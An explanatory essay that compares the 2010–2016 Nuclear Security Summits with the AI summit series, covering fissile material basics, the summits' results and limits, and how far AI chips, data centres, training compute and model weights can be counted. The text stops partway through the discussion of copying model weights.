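# Why nuclear materials security suited leaders' summits, and how frontier AI differs

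## The Nuclear Security Summits and the AI summits

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings between 2010 and 2016 at which the leaders of about fifty countries worked on keeping the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists. The AI summits, a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Neither series has produced a treaty, and both have relied on voluntary promises. Even so, according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), governments made more than 260 national commitments at the first three nuclear summits and had carried out over three-quarters of them by the time of the fourth. Whether the AI summits can achieve similar results may depend on how alike the two subjects are.

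### Uranium, plutonium and the crude bomb

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split in a fast, self-sustaining chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Mined uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Nuclear Security Summit 2016's *Commonly Used Terms*, a glossary for reporters, defines HEU as uranium with at least 20% U-235. Anything below that is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 5% or less. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to around 90%, but the glossary also counts lower grades of HEU as weapon-usable, including the fuel of some civilian research reactors.

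Plutonium is almost entirely man-made. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238, the most common uranium isotope, absorbs a neutron. The spent fuel containing it is so radioactive that a thief would have great trouble handling it. A reprocessing plant can extract the plutonium chemically, but this separated plutonium no longer has that protection. "Weapons-usable material" covers HEU and separated plutonium.

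*Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, finds that acquiring enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) is the most difficult step in constructing an improvised nuclear device. Producing HEU takes large industrial plants, which are beyond the means of any non-state group. Making a crude weapon from existing HEU is less demanding, and a determined group might find the expertise, according to the study. A would-be nuclear terrorist therefore has to steal the material or buy it from someone who did, so governments can block the most difficult step by guarding their stocks well or getting rid of them.

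A bomb requires little nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear agency, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which the making of one bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium (HEU) containing 25 kilograms of U-235, according to the IAEA definitions reproduced by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, and either amount would fit in the boot of a small car.

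Nuclear materials security means protecting these materials from theft, diversion and sabotage. It differs from arms control, which limits the weapons that states own, and from safeguards, the inspections through which the IAEA gives assurance that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes (IAEA, 2015). At a research reactor that stores a few dozen kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a safeguards inspector checks whether the government has secretly moved any of it into a weapons programme. A security officer guards against burglars, or a technician who has access and needs money. An arms-control negotiator has little reason to think about the reactor, since it holds no warheads.

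### From Prague to the fourth summit

All three subjects appear in the speech that launched the summits, President Barack Obama's *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic* (2009). On 5 April 2009, Obama first called for a new arms reduction treaty with Russia, a ban on nuclear tests, and an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. He then said he wanted to strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more states, by giving inspections more resources. He discussed terrorism last and called it the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. He argued that one weapon in one city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, that al-Qaida had declared that it wanted a bomb, and that there was unsecured material across the globe. He announced an effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within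 4 years" and proposed that the United States host a summit on the subject within the next year.

A small group of officials planned the event. Laura Holgate recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that when she arrived at the US National Security Council in August 2009, she was given a thin file and asked to design it. Her group chose about fifty countries from every continent, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable material. They worked outside the United Nations, partly to keep the meeting small enough for a real discussion and partly to avoid the pitfalls of UN negotiating procedure. Each leader appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who prepared the meeting and had enough authority to get promises carried out at home.

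The first summit met in Washington on 12 and 13 April 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records 47 national delegations, 38 of them led by a head of state or government. The White House's *Key Facts about the Nuclear Security Summit* (2010) described the threat as over 2,000 tons of plutonium and HEU in dozens of countries, and 18 documented cases of theft or loss. The leaders endorsed Obama's four-year goal and adopted a work plan of practical steps, including converting civilian facilities from HEU to material that can't be used in weapons. That same month the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their strategic arms, which they had negotiated separately.

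Seoul hosted the second summit on 26 and 27 March 2012. Six more countries joined, bringing the total to 53. The summit came a year after the Fukushima reactor disaster in Japan, and its agenda expanded to include the security of radioactive sources and the overlap between nuclear security and nuclear safety. The same 53 countries met in The Hague on 24 and 25 March 2014, where the leaders also worked through an exercise about a radioactive device. Russia stayed away from the last summit, held in Washington on 31 March and 1 April 2016. The other participants agreed on action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA, the UN and the police organisation INTERPOL, to continue the work. The Arms Control Association notes that the summits dealt with civil material throughout and did not address the security of military stocks.

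Each summit ended in a communiqué that all the participants accepted, and its recommendations were voluntary and full of caveats. More specific promises came in two other forms. One was the "house gift", a single country's pledge or finished action, announced at the summit. All 53 countries brought a pledge to at least one of the meetings, and governments reported their progress at each later summit. The gifts varied considerably in importance. In 2014 Japan offered to hand over 700 pounds (about 320 kilograms) of plutonium and HEU to the United States, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported from The Hague. Finland's pledges that year included hosting the next full meeting of an anti-terrorism partnership.

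A "gift basket" was a joint pledge by whichever countries were willing. Countries presented the first 13 at Seoul in 2012, followed by 14 in The Hague and 21 at the final summit. Some involved only a few countries, such as the one Canada, Mexico and the United States formed to convert Mexico's research reactor from HEU to LEU. Others were much larger. In 2014 the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands led a statement, joined by 32 other states, that committed its signatories to meet the intent of the IAEA's security recommendations. A country that disliked a basket could stay out of it and still sign the communiqué.

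### Frontier AI and its summits

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single such model can hold a conversation, write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that is at the frontier when released usually falls behind within a year or two, as more capable models appear.

Developers train such a model rather than writing it line by line. They start with an enormous set of numbers and run vast amounts of text and other data through the system, adjusting the numbers after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model or train it further without the developer's help. Some companies keep their weights on their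 own servers and sell access to the model. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips in large data centres supply it. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of these chips for months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer, but serving many millions of users also takes a great deal of compute.

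Governments have held four summits on AI so far and have planned a fifth.

| Place | Dates | Host | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by governments on AI risks |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from companies |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and United Kingdom did not sign |
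| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 (leaders' meeting) | India | New Delhi Declaration |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | |

The early meetings also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) count the report among the series' achievements, along with the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' commitments. They also describe the series as improvised and recommend a more formal structure if it is to keep its influence.

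Accounts of the New Delhi summit give different dates because the event had two parts. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) announced a five-day programme from 16 to 20 February, with an exhibition of more than 300 stands. For the shorter leaders' part, PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) listed a welcome on the evening of the 18th and the formal opening the next day, with more than 20 heads of state and government expected. India's IT ministry dates the summit to 18 and 19 February in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

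The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) had wide support. An official copy lists 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The text covers seven themes, from energy efficiency to job skills, but commits its signatories to little. They "take note of" a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and "recognize the development" of a voluntary, non-binding collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The nuclear communiqués were also voluntary and hedged. The main difference is that governments at the nuclear summits also brought individual pledges, known as house gifts, and reported on them at the next meeting. The AI summits have not developed a comparable routine.

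Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced at the New Delhi meeting that Geneva would host the next summit, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle-physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading preparations, and a series of smaller events will precede the summit. The Swiss government hopes for partnerships and joint approaches that outlast the meeting, but it is not yet known what countries will bring to it.

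### What a leaders' meeting is for

Holgate recalls that her group began in 2009 by asking, "What outcomes would make it worthwhile to convene presidents, prime ministers, and kings?" She writes that specialists already understood how to improve nuclear security, but the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions was lacking. A president can supply that will in person. Applying her question to AI requires knowing which features of nuclear security made it useful to bring leaders together, and whether frontier AI has them.

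An argument from one case to another can fail because of a disanalogy, a difference between the cases that weakens the inference. Uranium and software differ in many ways, but many of those differences don't affect whether leaders' summits would suit frontier AI as they suited nuclear materials security. The differences that matter affect whether a leader can bring a definite promise to a summit, has the power to keep it, and can show the other leaders the result two years later.

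## Why the nuclear summits produced results

Gary Samore, who managed the Nuclear Security Summits during Obama's first term, thought their main value was to "create an action forcing event". Leaders wanted something concrete to announce when they arrived, so their governments had to prepare it by a fixed date. William Tobey, who had helped run American nuclear security programmes under George W. Bush, quotes this explanation in *Descending From the Summit* (2016) and largely agrees with it. He knew how much work had begun before the first summit, and perhaps had some interest in pointing it out.

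### How the deadline worked

Laura Holgate, who designed the summits under Samore, told Tatsujiro Suzuki in an interview, *Nuclear Security Policy of the Obama Administration* (2018), that leaders who had agreed to attend would not want to turn up "either ignorant or empty-handed". Her colleagues therefore asked what step would do the most good for each invited country to take. For some it was ratifying a treaty, giving the IAEA more money or tightening a regulation. For many it was dealing with uranium or plutonium on their own soil. American embassies and senior officials then pressed each government to take that step, sometimes offering technical help.

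Preparing for the summits also involved officials below the leader. According to Tobey, Anne Harrington, a senior US nuclear security official, observed that if the leader had to know about the subject, the minister did too, and so on down. The progress reports due at each later summit kept governments under pressure. The leaders' own conversation may have mattered least. Rohlfing (2016) notes in *Nuclear Security Summits – A Model for Multilateral Diplomacy* that they spent only a few hours on nuclear security together at the final summit. Their sherpas had done most of the negotiating long before.

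Leaders set deadlines on many subjects and miss them, so the deadline can't be the whole explanation. Tobey thinks three things came together around 2009 and are unlikely to do so again in the same way. The problem was urgent and affected every country's security. A new American president cared about it and was extraordinarily popular abroad. And governments had a ready agenda of useful actions they could carry out.

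In 24 countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center, confidence that the US president would do the right thing in world affairs rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009, when Obama took office. Tobey writes that foreign leaders wanted to be seen with Obama and were happy to discuss nuclear security in exchange. *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes states with little previous interest in the issue lining up for photographs with the president. Holgate's team had counted on Obama's "star power" to draw in leaders who had other priorities and to help extract promises from them.

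A ready agenda helped just as much. Before the first summit, officials had planned many reactor conversions, removals of material and security upgrades. According to Tobey, these projects lacked only final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. A president or prime minister can give that approval quickly.

### Six enabling conditions

Obama's popularity was a fact about one host at one time. The rest of the explanation concerns the subject, and it yields six enabling conditions, meaning features of a subject that help a meeting of leaders produce results:

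1. A countable object: the subject involves a physical thing that a country can count, so a leader can announce a definite amount and later show that it has gone.
2. State authority: the government holds the thing, or controls whoever does, so the leader's promise is one that the state can keep.
3. An agreed harm: the leaders agree on what they are trying to prevent and believe that it would hurt their own countries too.
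4. No penalty for acting first: a country that acts before the others does not fall behind them.
5. A known and lasting remedy: specialists already know what to do, and the work stays done.
6. A narrow agenda: the subject is small enough for one meeting, and leaders can keep it apart from older quarrels.

Each condition has a basis in what the three wrote or said, though none of them drew up such a list. The first is that there is something to count or show, which Samore's "tangible achievements" require. Tobey's stalled projects moved because the decision belonged to the government, which is the second condition, and his urgent, shared problem is the third. The fourth is his observation that a country could improve its nuclear security alone without being worse off than its peers. The fifth combines his ready agenda with Holgate's view that specialists already knew the prescription. The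 sixth comes from Holgate's essay in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018), where she explains that the organisers focused narrowly on the security of material and left disarmament, nonproliferation and nuclear energy to other forums, where the debates were growing more bitter.

### What the summits produced

Here, a summit is productive if it leads governments to do something practical that they would otherwise have done later or not at all. By this test, shipping uranium out of a research reactor counts for much more than issuing a communiqué.

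By Tobey's count, 13 countries and Taiwan got rid of all their HEU during the summit years. More than three tonnes of weapons-usable material went into secure storage in the United States or Russia. Physical protection improved at 32 buildings holding such material, and 328 border crossings received radiation detectors.

Other counts differ somewhat. The White House lists 14 countries and Taiwan, and the UK government reports almost 3,000 kilograms removed from 27 countries. Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, call Argentina the 18th state to clear out its weapons-usable material since the process began. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries with dates, but the last three finished after the final summit. The lists cover different periods, and some cover only HEU while others include plutonium.

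The number of commitments varies far more.

| Source | Commitments | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kutchesfahani and colleagues | More than 935 | Finished and ongoing national actions across all four summits |
| White House | About 350 | More than 260 at the first three summits and nearly 90 at the fourth |
| Tobey | Nearly 300 | National commitments, with only about 12 of them in 2016 |

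Kutchesfahani and colleagues worked mainly from governments' progress reports and profiled each of the 53 countries, listing between 8 and 30 items per country. Algeria's profile includes a promise to use only low-enriched uranium, which bears directly on the risk of a bomb, and a master's degree course in nuclear security. The study calls its 935 items commitments, while the Arms Control Association's press release, *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, calls them actions. The study's tally by summit gives more than 70 national commitments in 2010 and more than 100 at each later meeting, far fewer than 935 in total. Tobey warns that it is sometimes hard to tell a new commitment from work already going on, which probably explains much of the disagreement about 2016.

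All these totals depend heavily on what governments chose to report, and before the 2012 summit they rejected a proposal for a common reporting form. Adding up pledges also doesn't show how much security improved. The tonnes of material removed and the number of countries cleared of it are better evidence, because somebody had to pack and ship the material, and in most cases another country had to accept it.

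### Caused or only hastened

The White House said in 2016 that this progress would "almost certainly not all have transpired" without the forcing effect of a summit. That claim is hard to dispute because it doesn't specify how much of the progress depended on the summits.

Much had been done before the first summit. By the end of 2008, according to Tobey, American programmes had moved nearly two tonnes of fissile material to secure storage and helped convert 52 research reactors in 30 countries from HEU to LEU. Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security* (2015), reports that 16 countries and Taiwan eliminated their stocks between 1992 and 2009, or about one a year. On the dated list in Kutchesfahani and colleagues, 11 countries finished eliminating theirs between the first summit and the last, or nearly two a year. The pace therefore seems to have roughly doubled, although the figures are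 imprecise. Taiwan, for example, appears both in Loukianova's count for the earlier period and in Tobey's for the summit years.

Removals would probably have speeded up somewhat even without the summits, because the work already had more money and a dedicated organisation. In 2004 the United States had set up the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a programme to bring back civilian HEU and convert the reactors that used it. Loukianova describes it as the "muscle" behind Obama's four-year goal. Bush had also doubled the budgets for nuclear security assistance after the attacks of September 2001.

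Five of the 14 cleared countries (Serbia, Austria, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and Ghana) never took part in a summit, so their leaders had no fear of arriving empty-handed. American officials may have wanted to finish those removals in time to announce them, but a country clearly did not need to attend a summit to give up its HEU.

The dates suggest that the deadlines had some effect on the countries that did attend. Ukraine and Mexico both finished removing their HEU in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina announced at the final summit that it had eliminated its last HEU. Ukraine is the most persuasive case. Holgate recalls that the American side made the request to Ukraine's president in 2010, when the country was stable. Ukraine promised to remove all its HEU and did so within two years. Some of it had been in Kharkiv, which was caught up in the unrest after Russia's intervention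 in 2014. Ukraine might eventually have agreed without a summit, but a removal delayed past 2014 might never have happened, so speeding up the removal may have been as valuable as causing it.

A few other results look like direct effects of the summits. At the first summit the United States promised to invite an international team, organised through the IAEA, to review security at one of its reactors, which it had never done before. Britain and France later invited reviews too. Malin and Roth write that China and India had not been open to the joint statement on meeting the IAEA's security recommendations until they signed it at the 2016 summit.

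The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt with material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended it to civil material in storage and use, but by 2009 only about 20 countries had ratified it. By 2016 about 100 had, enough to bring it into force. All but six of the 53 summit countries had joined by 2018. The summits don't account for all of this increase, since 52 of the ratifications after April 2010 came from countries that never attended, according to Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

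Reactor conversions, by contrast, fell worldwide from 18 in one five-year period to 9 in the next, which ran from 2009 to 2014, according to Tobey. He adds that more reactors closed during the second period, mainly in Russia, and that some of the remaining ones faced technical barriers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists roundtable *What path for nuclear security beyond the 2016 summit?* reports that 24 HEU reactors had been shut down or converted since the summits began. The fall in conversions is therefore weaker evidence against the summits than it first appears. Some of the remaining reactors could not switch until engineers had developed a denser LEU fuel, and a leader's deadline could do little to speed up that work.

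The leaders' attention did not always bring more money either. Weeks before the last summit, Obama asked Congress for 24% less for nuclear security cooperation than it had provided the year before. His administration said many projects were complete and work in Russia had ended, but Tobey thinks the United States was passing up further progress.

The evidence suggests that the summits mainly sped up an existing programme. Most of the material would probably have moved anyway, though some of it years later. Promises that needed a president's personal decision, such as Ukraine's, are the least likely to have been made without the summits.

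### Where the summits fell short

If the six conditions explain the results, the summits should have produced less in the parts of nuclear security where those conditions were missing. The summits allow a rough test, because the same leaders discussed several kinds of problem at the same meetings.

Military stocks make up about 83% of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium, but Malin and Roth find that most of the summits' concrete progress concerned civilian material. The communiqués applied in principle to all nuclear material, and the first explicitly mentioned material used in weapons. The Dutch hosts tried to draw more attention to military stocks in 2014, but Loukianova reports no concrete outcome. Governments keep these stocks secret for national security, so a leader cannot easily show what has been achieved or let others check it. Holgate adds that fewer than ten countries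 have military material, and that the other countries have been unable to say precisely what they expect of those that do.

Governments can cooperate on military material, even though it didn't suit an announcement in front of fifty leaders. By the end of 2008, the United States had completed security upgrades at 148 Russian sites storing weapons or material. The two countries did this bilaterally, with American money.

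Disarmament caused a different problem. Many countries without nuclear weapons resent how slowly the nuclear powers are disarming. CSIS argues that this dispute hardly affected nuclear security while it was a low-level technical matter. Raising nuclear security to the level of leaders linked it to disarmament. Several states pushed for stronger language on disarmament in the 2012 communiqué, and negotiators did not reach consensus until the final days before the summit. The agenda had become somewhat less narrow, and the communiqué suffered as a result. House gifts and gift baskets were less vulnerable to this problem because they did not need everyone's agreement.

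By 2016 South America and Central and Eastern Europe had eliminated their HEU, and Southeast Asia was close to doing so. Supporters of the summits wanted these regions to declare themselves permanently HEU-free. Holgate writes that the attempt failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of using HEU to power naval vessels, or perhaps for nuclear energy. Giving up old research fuel had required little sacrifice, but renouncing HEU permanently meant surrendering an option that other countries would keep.

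The summits also produced less consistent results where security needed constant upkeep. Once uranium has left a country, it no longer needs guarding there, but guards at a working facility must be paid every year. According to Tobey, Belgium moved to station armed guards at its nuclear facilities only after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, when three summits had already taken place. Malin and Roth named six countries that still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities in 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted the 2014 summit.

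Russia's absence from the last summit fits the six conditions less well. The uranium and plutonium were as countable as before, and the methods of protecting them were just as well known. Russia officially said that the political agenda had run its course and that the organisers were interfering in the work of bodies such as the IAEA. Tobey and Loukianova both give more weight to the breakdown in relations with Washington over Ukraine. Tobey suggests that the summits were so closely identified with Obama that his personal appeal turned from an asset into a liability. A subject can therefore meet all six conditions and still lose a crucial participant because of a quarrel with the host. The summit went ahead without Russia, which held the largest stockpile of weapons-usable material, and other governments still arrived with results.

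Belarus and South Africa are also a problem for the list. Each held hundreds of kilograms of HEU, and shipping it out or diluting it to LEU would have been a familiar job, but Malin and Roth blame political obstacles for the lack of progress. The conditions seem to make results more likely without guaranteeing them in any particular country.

The years since 2016 offer an imperfect test of how much the leaders contributed. Ministers were supposed to keep bringing pledges to IAEA meetings, but Holgate writes that this effort foundered, and that in 2024 the delegations could not even agree on a final statement. The subject had hardly changed and the leaders were no longer there, but other conditions had changed too. The easiest removals of nuclear material were complete, international relations were worse, and some countries that had not been invited to the summits objected to building on the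 summits' conclusions.

### What one series of summits can prove

There was only one series of Nuclear Security Summits, and no one can know what would have happened from 2010 to 2016 without them. The main accounts of why they worked come from people who organised them or had run related programmes. The six conditions come from the same accounts, so treating the summits' overall success as proof of those conditions would be circular. Contrasts within the nuclear field are better evidence because the conditions could have failed to fit them. The conditions do broadly fit, except in the cases of Russia, Belarus and South Africa.

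Even so, the contrasts cannot show which conditions mattered most, because HEU at a civilian research reactor usually met all six, while military stocks failed several. The summits provide little evidence on whether a subject that met only four would do nearly as well as one that met them all, or would produce nothing.

### When a difference defeats an analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear field for lessons about governing AI. Critics of such comparisons commonly object that AI is a general-purpose, software-based technology, that private companies lead its development, that it changes very quickly, and that people disagree about its risks.

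Hatz accepts that these differences make it hard to copy nuclear policies directly, but she argues that the comparison has other uses that require less similarity, such as supplying concepts or warnings. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Although software differs from uranium, an AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage might well be rejected for the same reason.

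Asking whether leaders' summits would suit AI means asking whether the nuclear approach can be copied, which is the most demanding use of an analogy. Even then, a difference between the two fields defeats the argument only if it removes one of the six conditions and nothing else replaces it. Physical resemblance can matter little even within the nuclear field. HEU in a weapons programme and HEU in a civilian reactor may be almost the same metal, yet the summits achieved far more with the civilian material. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, yet Japan shipped both to the United States under a single pledge. A critic who points out that AI models are software therefore also has to show that this removes a condition, for example by making the models harder to count or putting them beyond a government's control.

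Hardly any of the literature has tested AI in this way. Hatz sorts the works into four areas: the early years of nuclear technology, international security and arms races, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Most of the international comparisons are with weapons or the IAEA. Nuclear materials security appears mainly in proposals to control AI chips as governments control fissile material. Those comparisons largely concern restraining rivals and checking whether they comply. The Nuclear Security Summits had the more modest aim of getting each government to protect or remove dangerous material within its own borders.

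## Whether the dangerous thing can be counted

A government that has sent away its last highly enriched uranium (HEU) can say so in one sentence, and other governments can check it. The IAEA keeps accounts of the HEU in countries without nuclear weapons, so its inspectors know what a country had, and the country that takes the material knows what arrived. Finding a single HEU fuel element in the old store later would disprove the claim.

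### How much makes a bomb

The unit in these accounts is the significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary still sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU. At a facility with weapons-usable material, inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity or more during the accounting period. They also have to detect a diversion in time, so the IAEA estimates how long each material would take to turn into bomb components. Plutonium or HEU metal would take seven to ten days, and material inside spent fuel would take one to three months. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months because it needs further enrichment first.

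Some experts think the amounts are too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting them by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would bring them down to about 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of U-235. A smaller unit would require closer inspection at a working plant, but it would make no difference in a country that has no HEU left.

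### Three tonnes out of 1,873

Just over three tonnes of nuclear material went into secure storage during the summits, about 0.16% of world stocks by weight. Tobey put those stocks in 2016 at 1,873 tonnes, made up of 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of separated plutonium.

The world total has hardly changed since. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, publishes regular estimates. Its *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium stock is still growing. According to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), France's holdings rose by 3 tonnes in one year, roughly the weight of everything removed during the summits.

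Even so, removing those three tonnes was enough to clear 13 countries and Taiwan of HEU. A terrorist group needs a few dozen kilograms from one badly guarded place, however many tonnes exist elsewhere. If a research reactor has HEU containing 60 kilograms of U-235, shipping out half would leave 30 kilograms, still more than a significant quantity. Shipping out the rest would end the risk at that site. The summits' useful measure was therefore the number of sites or countries cleared. By this measure the work is well advanced, since IPFM estimates that countries without nuclear weapons now hold only about 4 tonnes of HEU.

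### What the nuclear accounts miss

Counting is easiest when the material comes in solid pieces, such as the fuel elements of a research reactor. A plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid has to measure it, and every measurement has some error. The difference between the recorded amount and the amount inspectors measure is called "material unaccounted for". If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and could measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA's list of known concealment methods includes hiding a theft within this margin, using dummy fuel elements, and borrowing material from another site for an inspection.

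Governments have also lost material through neglect. Tobey writes that a large quantity of highly enriched uranium disappeared in the United States in 1965. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not require private owners to secure such material until after that loss.

The largest stocks are the least open to checking because they are military. Based on IPFM's figures, less than 1% of the world's HEU is under international safeguards. Outsiders estimate much of the rest from what they believe each state has produced. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less transparent about their arsenals. Civilian reporting has gaps too. By March 2026, China had sent the IAEA no plutonium declaration for any year after 2016, and the United States had skipped its report for 2023.

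An inspector who checks only what a government declares can also miss whole facilities. Baker's (2023) review of nuclear inspections, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. The IAEA later gained wider powers, and Baker found no known major failure where the strengthened system applies. The summits largely avoided this problem because governments volunteered to give up material that the IAEA mostly already knew about, and they had little reason to hide any of it.

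### Counting chips and data centres

With AI, it is less obvious what to count. The candidates are chips, the data centres that house them, the computation used for training, the models, and their dangerous capabilities.

Chips are physical goods that companies buy and sell, so they leave records. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many exist from chipmakers' earnings, company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. Because some chips are much faster than others, it converts the counts into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

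The total for AI chips goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of Broadcom's shipments in the previous quarter. By contrast, the world's plutonium stock took almost a decade to grow by an eighth.

Sales figures also leave out a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks which company owns the chips, which may differ from the company that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. The data exclude smuggled chips, assign a significant minority of the world's AI compute to a category called "Other", and don't show where each chip is.

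Data centres are easier to locate, provided they are large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce an international AI agreement, concludes that satellites can reliably find a data centre drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. At that size it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

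The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a satellite image gives little indication of whether a data centre's chips are training new models or running existing ones for customers.

### Training compute and the shrinking threshold

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can add them up from its own records. Outsiders estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of capacity in use. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of capacity would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

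Some governments have used such totals to decide which models deserve attention. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) described the order. Epoch AI has since estimated that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

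The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the relationship changes over time. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. A fixed threshold T stops catching models of that ability once *t* exceeds log(C₀ ÷ T) ÷ log(g). The table starts from a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and assumes two different rates of improvement. Both rates are illustrative.

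| Years later | Compute needed if it halves each year | Compute needed if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, an equally able model no longer has to be reported after about two years and four months at the slower rate, or about a year and a half at the faster one. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but at the faster rate it would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ within five years, which would put many more developers above it. Baker accepts that thresholds would need updating, as do Sastry and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues add that improving a finished model typically takes much less compute than the main training, so a developer could train a model below the threshold and improve it later.

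There is also little agreement on where the line should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international rules. Only four set a limit above which training would be banned, and those limits run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Some of that spread reflects differences in caution. The dispute over significant quantities of nuclear material concerns a factor of only about eight, and those amounts don't need to shrink every year.

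### Models, copies and capabilities

Anyone can list the released models, but the list would leave out those that companies keep for their own use. Further training also changes a model, and it isn't always clear when the result counts as a new one. The greater difficulty is that a model's weights are a file that can be copied any number of times.

A careful inventory should eventually show that uranium has been stolen, because less of it remains, even if measurement error hides the loss for a while. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory doesn't change, and only a record of the transfer, if there is one, would reveal what happened. Sastry and colleagues call trained models "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of a model doesn't prevent anyone else's.

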